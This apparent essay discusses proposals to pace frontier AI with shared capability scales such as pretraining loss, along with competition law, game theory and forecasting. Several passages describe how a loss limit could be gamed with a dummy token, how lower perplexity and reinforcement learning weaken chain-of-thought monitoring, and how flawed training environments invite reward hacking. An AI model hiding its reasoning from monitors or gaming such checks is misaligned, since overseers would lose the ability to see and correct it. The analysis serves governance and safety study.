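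If the fall is real, the simplest explanation may be that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply its accumulated improvements in quick succession, with computing power that earlier models hadn't used. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, enough time for another large training run of three or four months. If so, ordinary human research could produce the break without much help from AI.

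gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that it is the explanation to beat. The evidence from Anthropic fits it fairly well. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and one reason may be that Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If OpenAI was mainly using up a backlog, its curve should flatten again when the backlog runs out. If AI assistance is driving the fall, the curve has more reason to stay steep. A few more models should help to distinguish the two.

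METR also had to explain why the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index show no matching acceleration in early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggested a reason in a METR note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. They think a model's results depend on the quality of its base model and on how effectively it uses extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Benchmarks usually let a model use many tokens, so a company can raise its scores by improving either.

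On this hypothesis, OpenAI's progress before 2026 came largely from using tokens better, with little change in loss, and more of its progress since then has come from better base models. Benchmark scores could rise fairly smoothly throughout. The hypothesis fits the 2024 acceleration in benchmark scores that nostalgebraist pointed out, since OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. METR's researchers offer it only as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than METR's reports. If they are right, neither loss nor a benchmark index alone is a reliable guide to the pace of progress.

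### What Anthropic's figures add

Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own loss curve, which starts with Claude 1 in 2023. It ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Outsiders who saw only released models would have missed this jump, which is a good reason to include internal models in any shared reporting.

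Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" because a developer can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could therefore anticipate reaching a limit before it had a finished product to test. Loss also reflects improvements in data and training methods that computing power doesn't measure. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, often far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so a rule based only on computing power could exclude an important model that a loss limit would cover.

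But Kaplan sees three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the values.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

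With a pretraining loss limit of 0.89, OpenAI would have had to stop at GPT-4.5 but could have built o3, which scores 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on capability.

AECI covers tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning helps most, so these scores may exaggerate how much more generally capable o3 was. The objection still seems right, and Pachocki had conceded its main point, that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity.

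The third drawback Kaplan sees is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". If a training environment has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

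Better pretraining has its own dangers, though. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che et al., 2026), an OpenAI study that Pachocki helped supervise, found that models with lower perplexity can reason better without writing their reasoning down. This makes chain-of-thought monitors less useful, because they can only read what a model writes. The study found that reinforcement learning can also weaken monitoring, by making models better at controlling what they write. Its two measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they suggest that both ways of making models more capable also make them harder to oversee.

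This is probably the best argument for a loss limit, and it explains why Pachocki ties the limit to a new way of monitoring models. Loss misses a large part of general capability, but it is more directly useful as a warning that models can do more without visible reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link between loss and unwritten reasoning, and asks every frontier developer to publish how its models' loss relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning. The link isn't exact, because some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. A limit aimed at this risk should therefore include a direct measure of that ability.

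### Making a model look worse than it is

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could avoid a limit by raising its reported loss without making its model less useful. Changing how it arranges training or formats the evaluation might be enough. AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar objection in a comment on Manheim's post.

Even a crude change to a model could hide that it has passed the limit. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.70 and a company's model has passed it, with a loss of 0.66. The company alters the model so that it always assigns a tenth of its probability to a meaningless token that never appears in the test. The probability of every correct token falls to nine-tenths of what it was, which adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to the loss. The measured loss is now about 0.77, so the model appears to be safely short of the limit. In ordinary use, the company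 sets its software to ignore the meaningless token, and the model works exactly as before.

An inspector with access to the model would catch this easily. A company that left certain kinds of code out of pretraining and taught them afterwards would be harder to catch, since companies have legitimate reasons to rearrange training. Manheim replied that loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures, although he agreed that a developer could trivially game it by sabotaging performance on a particular dataset. That is a reason to keep the test text secret and change it occasionally, because a company would then have to make its model worse at predicting a wide range of material, which is more likely to have drawbacks for the company.

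Stein-Perlman's other objections would apply even if every company reported honestly. A limit on the models a company trains doesn't stop its researchers from finding better methods. These methods would accumulate during a pause, and the company, or a rival that stole them, could advance very quickly once the pause ended. He also thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He prefers limits on computing power or delays before deployment.

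The objection about resuming is more serious than the one about tokenizers. "A successor to CoT monitors" could mean anything from a promising prototype to a method that reliably catches a model trying to deceive its developers. Until the companies define it, a pause could end as soon as one of them announces a new monitoring tool, or it could last indefinitely. Manheim would first stop all training until developers agree on the rules, but that would require the kind of agreement Pachocki is still trying to start.

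### Where the two companies agree

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, sums up Kaplan's answer as "the brake would not work", which overstates the disagreement. Kaplan describes the drawbacks as problems that a complete pacing system would need to mitigate, and Pachocki never proposed using loss alone. Both companies want several measurements and accept that only the shapes of their published curves are comparable. They also want human oversight to keep up with AI systems that could speed up AI research, and Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without such oversight.

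They differ more on what to measure besides loss. Pachocki doesn't specify the "other measurements". Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside the waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for newly trained models. These measures would cover the gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss misses, but developers would again face the difficulties of measuring capability directly.

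Pachocki told *MIT Technology Review* in an interview published on 7 December that "we must establish a stopping point". The Rupture Brief notes that neither his post nor a later essay by OpenAI's leaders names an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's proposal includes evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic also says it will share data with OpenAI and others. Evaluators inside the companies could run each company's base models on the same secret text and publish the loss per byte, without either company having to give its rival any code.

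## Why do competing developers not adopt one scale?

By December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a loss curve and said they wanted shared measurements, but they still had no common scale. Some of the reasons are technical, such as different tokenizers and private test sets. Others come from competition, because a score can help a rival, make one company look worse than another, or change what a company owes under a contract. Competition law may also prohibit some of the agreements that developers would want a scale for, and Chinese developers have little reason to adopt scales they did not help to write. Most of these obstacles are much bigger for a common limit than for a common vocabulary.

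### What a score gives away

Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Within two days, Cotra and Denain had used the figures to work out when OpenAI's pretraining sharply accelerated, and another reader inferred that the acceleration had followed a long lull. A rival can learn from this that OpenAI's recent methods work and roughly when OpenAI began using them, which helps the rival decide what to copy and whom to hire.

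OpenAI published anyway, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. A loss curve shows a company's progress without revealing its methods. Anthropic seems to make about the same distinction, judging by what it redacted from METR's assessment. Revealing a score therefore has a real but tolerable downside, at least for two leading companies that both want an agreement. A company that is far behind might prefer to hide that from its investors.

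Developers could protect their secrets by publishing their figures late, but a limit on training needs recent figures because capabilities change quickly. At its recent pace, OpenAI's loss could reach the next range on Pachocki's list within about six months. Outsiders can compute scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from released models without learning any secrets, but a limit on training would have to cover unreleased models too.

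### Every company has a favourite measure

Huxiu's essay on GPT-6 Astra complains that the people who set the standard for AGI are also measured against it. The essay doesn't call this a conspiracy, since the builders know the technology best. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value and Google DeepMind by a profile of mental abilities, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei avoids the term and writes about "powerful AI".

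There is stronger evidence that companies report results selectively than that they design whole scales to suit themselves. OpenAI advertised the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, and Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 included the Remote Labor Index, on which the model easily beat Astra. But OpenAI also proposed pretraining loss as a common measure even though its own loss had barely moved for almost three years, so self-interest doesn't explain every choice.

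A company's preference between scales can also reverse once a score has consequences. Anthropic's tokenizer tends to give its models a lower loss per token, which would look good in an advertisement but would bring the company to a limit shared by all developers sooner.

The form of a limit also affects which developer benefits. Suppose the leading company scores 100 on a capability index, its rival scores 90, and both agree to stop at 105. The leader can gain only five more points and the rival can gain 15, so the leader loses its whole advantage. If they instead agree to progress at half their usual speed, the leader stays ahead for longer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic called for slower progress while it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. That is a good reason to want somebody else to write the rule, but whether the rule would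 favour Anthropic depends on whether it set a fixed ceiling or slowed everyone's progress.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft made a lot of money depend on reaching AGI without first agreeing on how to test for it. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the arrangement through the companies' public statements. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology that followed. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's board would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and the clause was meant to stop one company from owning something that OpenAI thought should benefit everyone.

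OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI relies on the phrase "most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a dispute over a licence worth billions of dollars. A 2023 agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024, used profit instead. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to estimate than general intelligence, but they are a poor measure of it. A narrow system that dominated online advertising might qualify, while a system as capable as any person might not if competitors sold similar ones cheaply.

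In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But the companies did not publish a test for the panel to apply, so the experts might well have had the same arguments that followed Astra's release.

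In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, they replaced both with dates. Microsoft (2026) said that its licence would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

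The clause may have failed for reasons other than its definition. The new agreement also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and Huxiu doesn't guess at the companies' motives. But Microsoft did praise the amended deal's "greater predictability", and a fixed date of 2032 leaves the companies little to dispute. When Brockman told reporters four months later that the AGI era had begun, his words no longer affected Microsoft's rights. OpenAI and Microsoft added a judge after six years and never published a usable test. Companies with opposing financial interests would do better to agree on a test and a judge before they sign.

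### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

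Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and a court cannot excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

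The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work on a model, and on similar models, when it fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is small. A formal agreement to stop is much riskier. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work. The commitments and checks that make a pause credible are also good evidence that the companies have made a prohibited agreement.

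Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to the companies' products sued them on 18 September. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal deal when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed the same day. They accept that each company may slow down by itself. These are only allegations, but a few public statements were enough to prompt the lawsuit.

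Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The reaction in Washington was mostly hostile. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration. The idea had some support in Congress, where senators tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

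Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for more limited cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of unnamed competition experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and its sample is small, but the distinction between setting a standard and restricting output seems right, because a company can report its loss per byte without agreeing to produce less.

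Competition law therefore explains the lack of a joint limit much better than the lack of a common scale. Companies should still be careful about privately exchanging figures on unreleased models, since the figures could help them coordinate their products. Giving the figures to a neutral tester would be safer.

### Scales written without Chinese developers

Huxiu's essay also points out that Chinese models have been catching up quickly, but Chinese developers took no part in defining AGI. They have had little part in the safety policies either. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to make safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit.

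Chinese researchers have their own proposals, such as the five levels of control described in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. These resemble Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and Critical Capability Levels. Chinese and Western developers therefore seem to disagree less about the ideas than about who gets to write the shared version.

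Agreement between developers matters little when a scale is only used to describe models, because METR can test DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek endorsing the time horizon as a measure. It matters much more when the scale is used to set a limit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. A limit that Chinese companies had not accepted would not ease that fear.

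### A two-company game

A simple game shows why developers can agree on a common vocabulary more easily than on a common limit. Company A uses letter grades for its models, and company B uses numbered levels. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's, in invented units.

| | B uses letters | B uses numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A uses letters | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses numbers | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Companies A and B start with different scales and each get a payoff of 1. Both would do better with either common scale, so they disagree only about which to choose. If they settle on letters, A gets 3 and B gets 2, and either company would drop to 1 by abandoning the shared scale. This is a coordination problem, and once both companies adopt a common scale, they don't need an enforcer to keep them on it.

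The companies can still fail to adopt a common scale. Suppose sharing a scale would reveal secrets and lower each company's payoff by 1.5. B would then get only 0.5 from using letters, less than the 1 it gets by keeping its own scale. A would refuse numbers for the same reason. A neutral tester who used only released models could prevent most of that loss.

The next table shows what happens when the companies have a common scale and must decide whether to stop at an agreed level.

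| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. A therefore continues whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by stopping. Axios called this by its usual name, the prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing on what the level means does not change these payoffs.

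A penalty can change a company's incentive to break a shared limit. Suppose continuing alone is worth 4 to the company, stopping together is worth 3, and a company that breaks the limit loses 3 if it is caught. With an even chance of getting caught, continuing alone is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 on average, which is less than stopping together. If the chance is only one in four, continuing alone is worth 3.25 and the limit fails. A good common scale can help by making violations easier to detect, but somebody still has to impose the penalty.

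The companies may also value the outcomes differently. Felstead quotes Anthropic's statement that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If Anthropic means this, racing ahead alone must be worth less to it than stopping together, perhaps 2 instead of 4. It would then stop if it were sure its rival had stopped, and a company with the same preferences would need verification but no penalty to do so. Both could still race if neither trusted the other to stop, since stopping alone is worth 0.

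Companies do sometimes pause alone. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks. The Rupture Brief quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that OpenAI's pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The prisoner's dilemma probably exaggerates how much a company loses from a short pause. It better describes stopping at a fixed level until somebody solves a safety problem, which could take years.

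### How the car industry got common levels

SAE International, a professional association for vehicle engineers, published its six levels of driving automation in January 2014. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need a driver to take over within certain areas or conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

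Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published a competing scale in 2012, and NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, had introduced its own in 2013. NHTSA abandoned its version in September 2016 and adopted SAE's for its policy on automated vehicles. Since 2021 it has also used the SAE levels to decide which crashes companies must report, so carmakers could hardly ignore the scale.

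The levels were also easy for rivals to adopt because they describe how the car and driver divide the work, not how well the car drives. A carmaker has to explain that division to its customers anyway. A clumsy shuttle can be rated Level 4 and an excellent car only Level 2, so carmakers could agree on the scale without revealing their methods or ranking their engineering. A scale of AI capability can't avoid measuring performance as easily.

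The car industry's shared SAE scale for driving automation did not stop misleading marketing. Tesla sold Level 2 systems under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In a 2019 survey by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using something called "Autopilot", compared with at most 33% for each of four rival systems' names. The survey tested product names rather than SAE levels, but it shows that an engineers' scale may have little influence on what buyers believe.

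Carmakers also had a reason to claim a low level. California required permits and reports from companies testing cars at Level 3 or above. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its city-driving feature was Level 2, which kept the feature outside those rules. At the same time, Tesla sold the feature as part of a package called "Full Self-Driving". Under SAE's scale, the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, so an outsider cannot determine the level just by watching the car drive.

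Level 3 caused a different problem, since it is unclear who is responsible for a crash in the seconds after the car signals the driver to take over. The SAE levels gave engineers and officials a common language, but lawmakers still had to decide who was responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this without relying on the levels. It sets a legal test for whether a car can drive itself safely, makes a company answerable for how an authorised car drives, and restricts the words sellers may use to describe cars.

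### How NASA's readiness levels spread

Stan Sadin of NASA devised the first technology readiness levels in 1974 to describe how close a new technology was to being used in space. They later grew from seven levels to nine, and in 1995 his colleague John Mankins wrote the detailed definitions that made them widely known. At Level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At Level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at Level 9 the technology has worked on a real mission.

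Technology readiness levels spread because large buyers and funders required them, so contractors and researchers who wanted the money had to use them whatever their rivals did. In 1999 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 23 technologies and found that projects ran into trouble when they relied on immature ones. It recommended that the Defense Department use the levels, and the department endorsed them in 2001. Since 2006 American law has required officials to certify that a major weapons programme's technology has worked "in a relevant environment" before full development begins, which is close to the definition of Level 6. The European Commission added its own version of the nine levels to its research funding rules in 2014.

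Widespread use of technology readiness levels did not make the scores consistent. For *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (2015), Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar interviewed employees of seven organisations and identified 15 difficulties, including some with complex systems and with the validity of assessments. A NASA study team found in 2016 that different parts of the agency interpreted the levels differently, four decades after NASA invented them. The term "relevant environment" often causes trouble. For example, a camera that has worked in Earth orbit is at Level 9 for another orbital mission, but that is very little evidence that it would survive on Venus. AI evaluators have a similar problem with harnesses, because a result from one harness may not hold in another.

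Both scales spread through the influence of an outside organisation that companies had to deal with, a regulator for SAE's levels and a paying customer for NASA's. Neither involved an agreement between rivals to stop at a particular level. A weapons programme waits at Level 6 because the buyer refuses to go further, not because its competitors have promised to wait. The two cases are therefore good evidence that competing companies can adopt one vocabulary, but almost no evidence that they can keep to a common limit.

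### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The developers already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 all its member companies signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack or misuse them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have exchanged material such as collections of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum's confidential channels protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, so the companies already have some of what they would need to compare test results.

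The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes common practice among its members and sorts their tests into three types. Testers may compare a new model with an older one that the developer has judged safe, check whether the new model removes a particular obstacle to an attack, or simulate much of the attack with and without the model's help. The report also lists perplexity on specialist texts as an early measure of progress. But it lets each developer choose its own method, and accepts that any approach that rigorously links evidence to conclusions "may be equally valid". Two members could therefore follow the report carefully and still produce results that can't be compared.

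The Forum's agreement is voluntary, and so is sharing with governments. Existing members decide who may join, and the plan to try sharing information with other frontier companies shows that some important developers are not members. Chinese companies would probably be the hardest to include. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that members use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who try to copy their models by extracting results from them. A Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that the Forum would judge its scores neutrally.

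The Forum is therefore much better suited to helping its members agree on shared terms than to getting them to stop at a shared limit. It could get them to define "significant" help with a cyber attack, or to report one test with the same harness and token budget. It can't punish a company that breaks a limit, as a regulator could, and if it organised a joint limit, its members could face the kind of lawsuit that followed Amodei's essay.

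## Do shared milestones improve forecasts?

Forecasters can agree among themselves on what they are predicting without waiting for rival companies to adopt a common scale. Readers can then compare the forecasts and later see which were right. There is much less evidence that such agreement makes the forecasts more accurate.

### How much the wording matters

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked 774 the same question about every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116.

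An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast date for all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks, even though both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

Grace and colleagues don't know why forecasts differ between the tasks and occupations questions. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have included physical work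 under occupations but not under tasks.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents named the year by which they would give the milestone a 50% chance, and others estimated its chance within a fixed number of years. For the tasks question, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. That 17-year gap is larger than the change since the 2022 survey, as the combined date had moved 13 years earlier after a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

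These dates are no longer current. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that result concerns policy and doesn't provide a date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for "HLMI" from an earlier group of forecasters. Grace and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their tasks milestone, but the AI Futures version covers only cognitive tasks, so slow progress on physical tasks such as wiring a house would not delay it.

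The wording of a question can affect forecasts even when the milestone is precisely defined. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites a 2023 survey about a very clear milestone, human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave a "1 in X" chance, with examples of other events' probabilities to guide them, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

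### What a forecastable milestone needs

To score a forecast, people need a resolution rule that specifies which result counts, a judge to apply it, and a deadline. They also need a plan in case the test becomes obsolete before then.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, shows how a forecast can go wrong without these details. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

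It would not be obvious whether the 2030 milestone had been reached, because the benchmark keeps getting new problems and a model may do worse on the next set. A good rule would name one set or require an average over several. It would also define the date as either when a company first gets the result in private or when outsiders can check it. If the benchmark's operators stopped adding problems in 2028, forecasters would need to know in advance whether the question would be void or move to a named successor.

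The rule for judging a milestone, such as which problem set counts, can decide who looks like the better forecaster. One common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a milestone an 80% chance and another gives it 30%. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.49 if the judge decides that it happened, but 0.64 and 0.09 if the judge decides that it didn't, which reverses their ranking.

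Metaculus, a site where people publish forecasts and get scored on them, has a question about "human-machine intelligence parity". *AGI is not a milestone* describes the question's criterion as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A judge can mark the exam answers, but the question could resolve "yes" well before most people would say machines had reached parity. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did almost perfectly on research-level mathematics but failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A system like that could plausibly pass the exam and still fail at most jobs.

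A forecasting question can also resolve too late. Some Metaculus criteria for AGI include robotics, so a question could stay open for years while AI did nearly all office work, because no robot met the criteria.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. It points out that a forecasting site has to define AGI narrowly enough to check, and a narrower definition is usually easier to meet. This probably explains some of the difference between Metaculus's 2033 and the 2047 in the survey of researchers, though the survey was also more than two years older.

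### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before led many people to revise their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of these revisions, which concern different events. The AI Futures Project gave a date for automated AI research. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a date for superintelligence.

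Patel (2026) settled on 2030 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Two weeks later he hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median date for "full automation" is 2040. The three gave several numbers that refer to different milestones, so the ten-year gap between Patel's and Erdil's dates may not reflect how much they disagree.

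| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | A "software-only singularity" | 10–20% over the next three years |
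| Erdil | "Full automation" | Median of 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | The same intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |

Patel's introduction to the discussion doesn't define "full automation". The term could include physical work, or require companies to have adopted the technology, and Patel's 2030 milestone requires neither. The ten-year gap between 2030 and 2040 therefore gives little idea of how much the two disagree.

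The closest match is AI that outperforms human experts. Patel expects it by 2030, which implies a probability above 50%, while Erdil gives about 20% before 2029. The deadlines differ by a year or two. Erdil's figure also covers only AI that arrives through an intelligence explosion, so his probability for such AI by any route must be at least as high. If adjusting for both differences raised his figure to 30% (an invented number), he and Patel would still disagree by more than 20 percentage points. Erdil and Kokotajlo are easier to compare because they gave probabilities for the same event by the same date. Their probabilities differ by more than 30 points, which they agreed was not a huge difference.

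The remaining disagreement is mostly about a mechanism called a software-only singularity. AI systems would have a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of outside data, but they would learn to use these so much more efficiently that each improvement speeds up the next. The world might then get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this will happen. Patel is impressed by how quickly AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. He thinks AI research is even better suited to this kind of progress, because a company mainly cares whether a new training recipe works and doesn't need a new theory to explain it.

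Evidence that automated research was running short of computing power should affect both forecasts, but a better definition of AGI wouldn't. A single date can also leave out much of what a forecaster believes. Someone told only that Erdil's median was 2040 would probably not guess that he gives AI a one-in-five chance of surpassing every human expert in just over two years.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

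Sarma and colleagues recommend separating three events. The first is when a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is when people deploy the capability in widely used products or workflows. The third is when it begins to measurably affect things like productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

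The gap between these events can be long. Electricity raised productivity in American factories only two to four decades after they first adopted it. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a very capable AI might help people deploy it, so past gaps are an unreliable guide to the length of this one.

The events can be hard to keep apart. Sarma and colleagues say that the event forecast for 2116 in the survey requires economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues had told respondents to ignore adoption. Some respondents may have made the same mistake.

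Definitions explain only part of the disagreement among forecasters. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They cite a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. They disagreed this widely even though few AI milestones are as well defined as this one, which AI reached the following year.

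### Dating one stage at a time

The AI Futures Project forecasts stages in the automation of research rather than a single date for AGI, and it publishes its reasons when it changes the dates.

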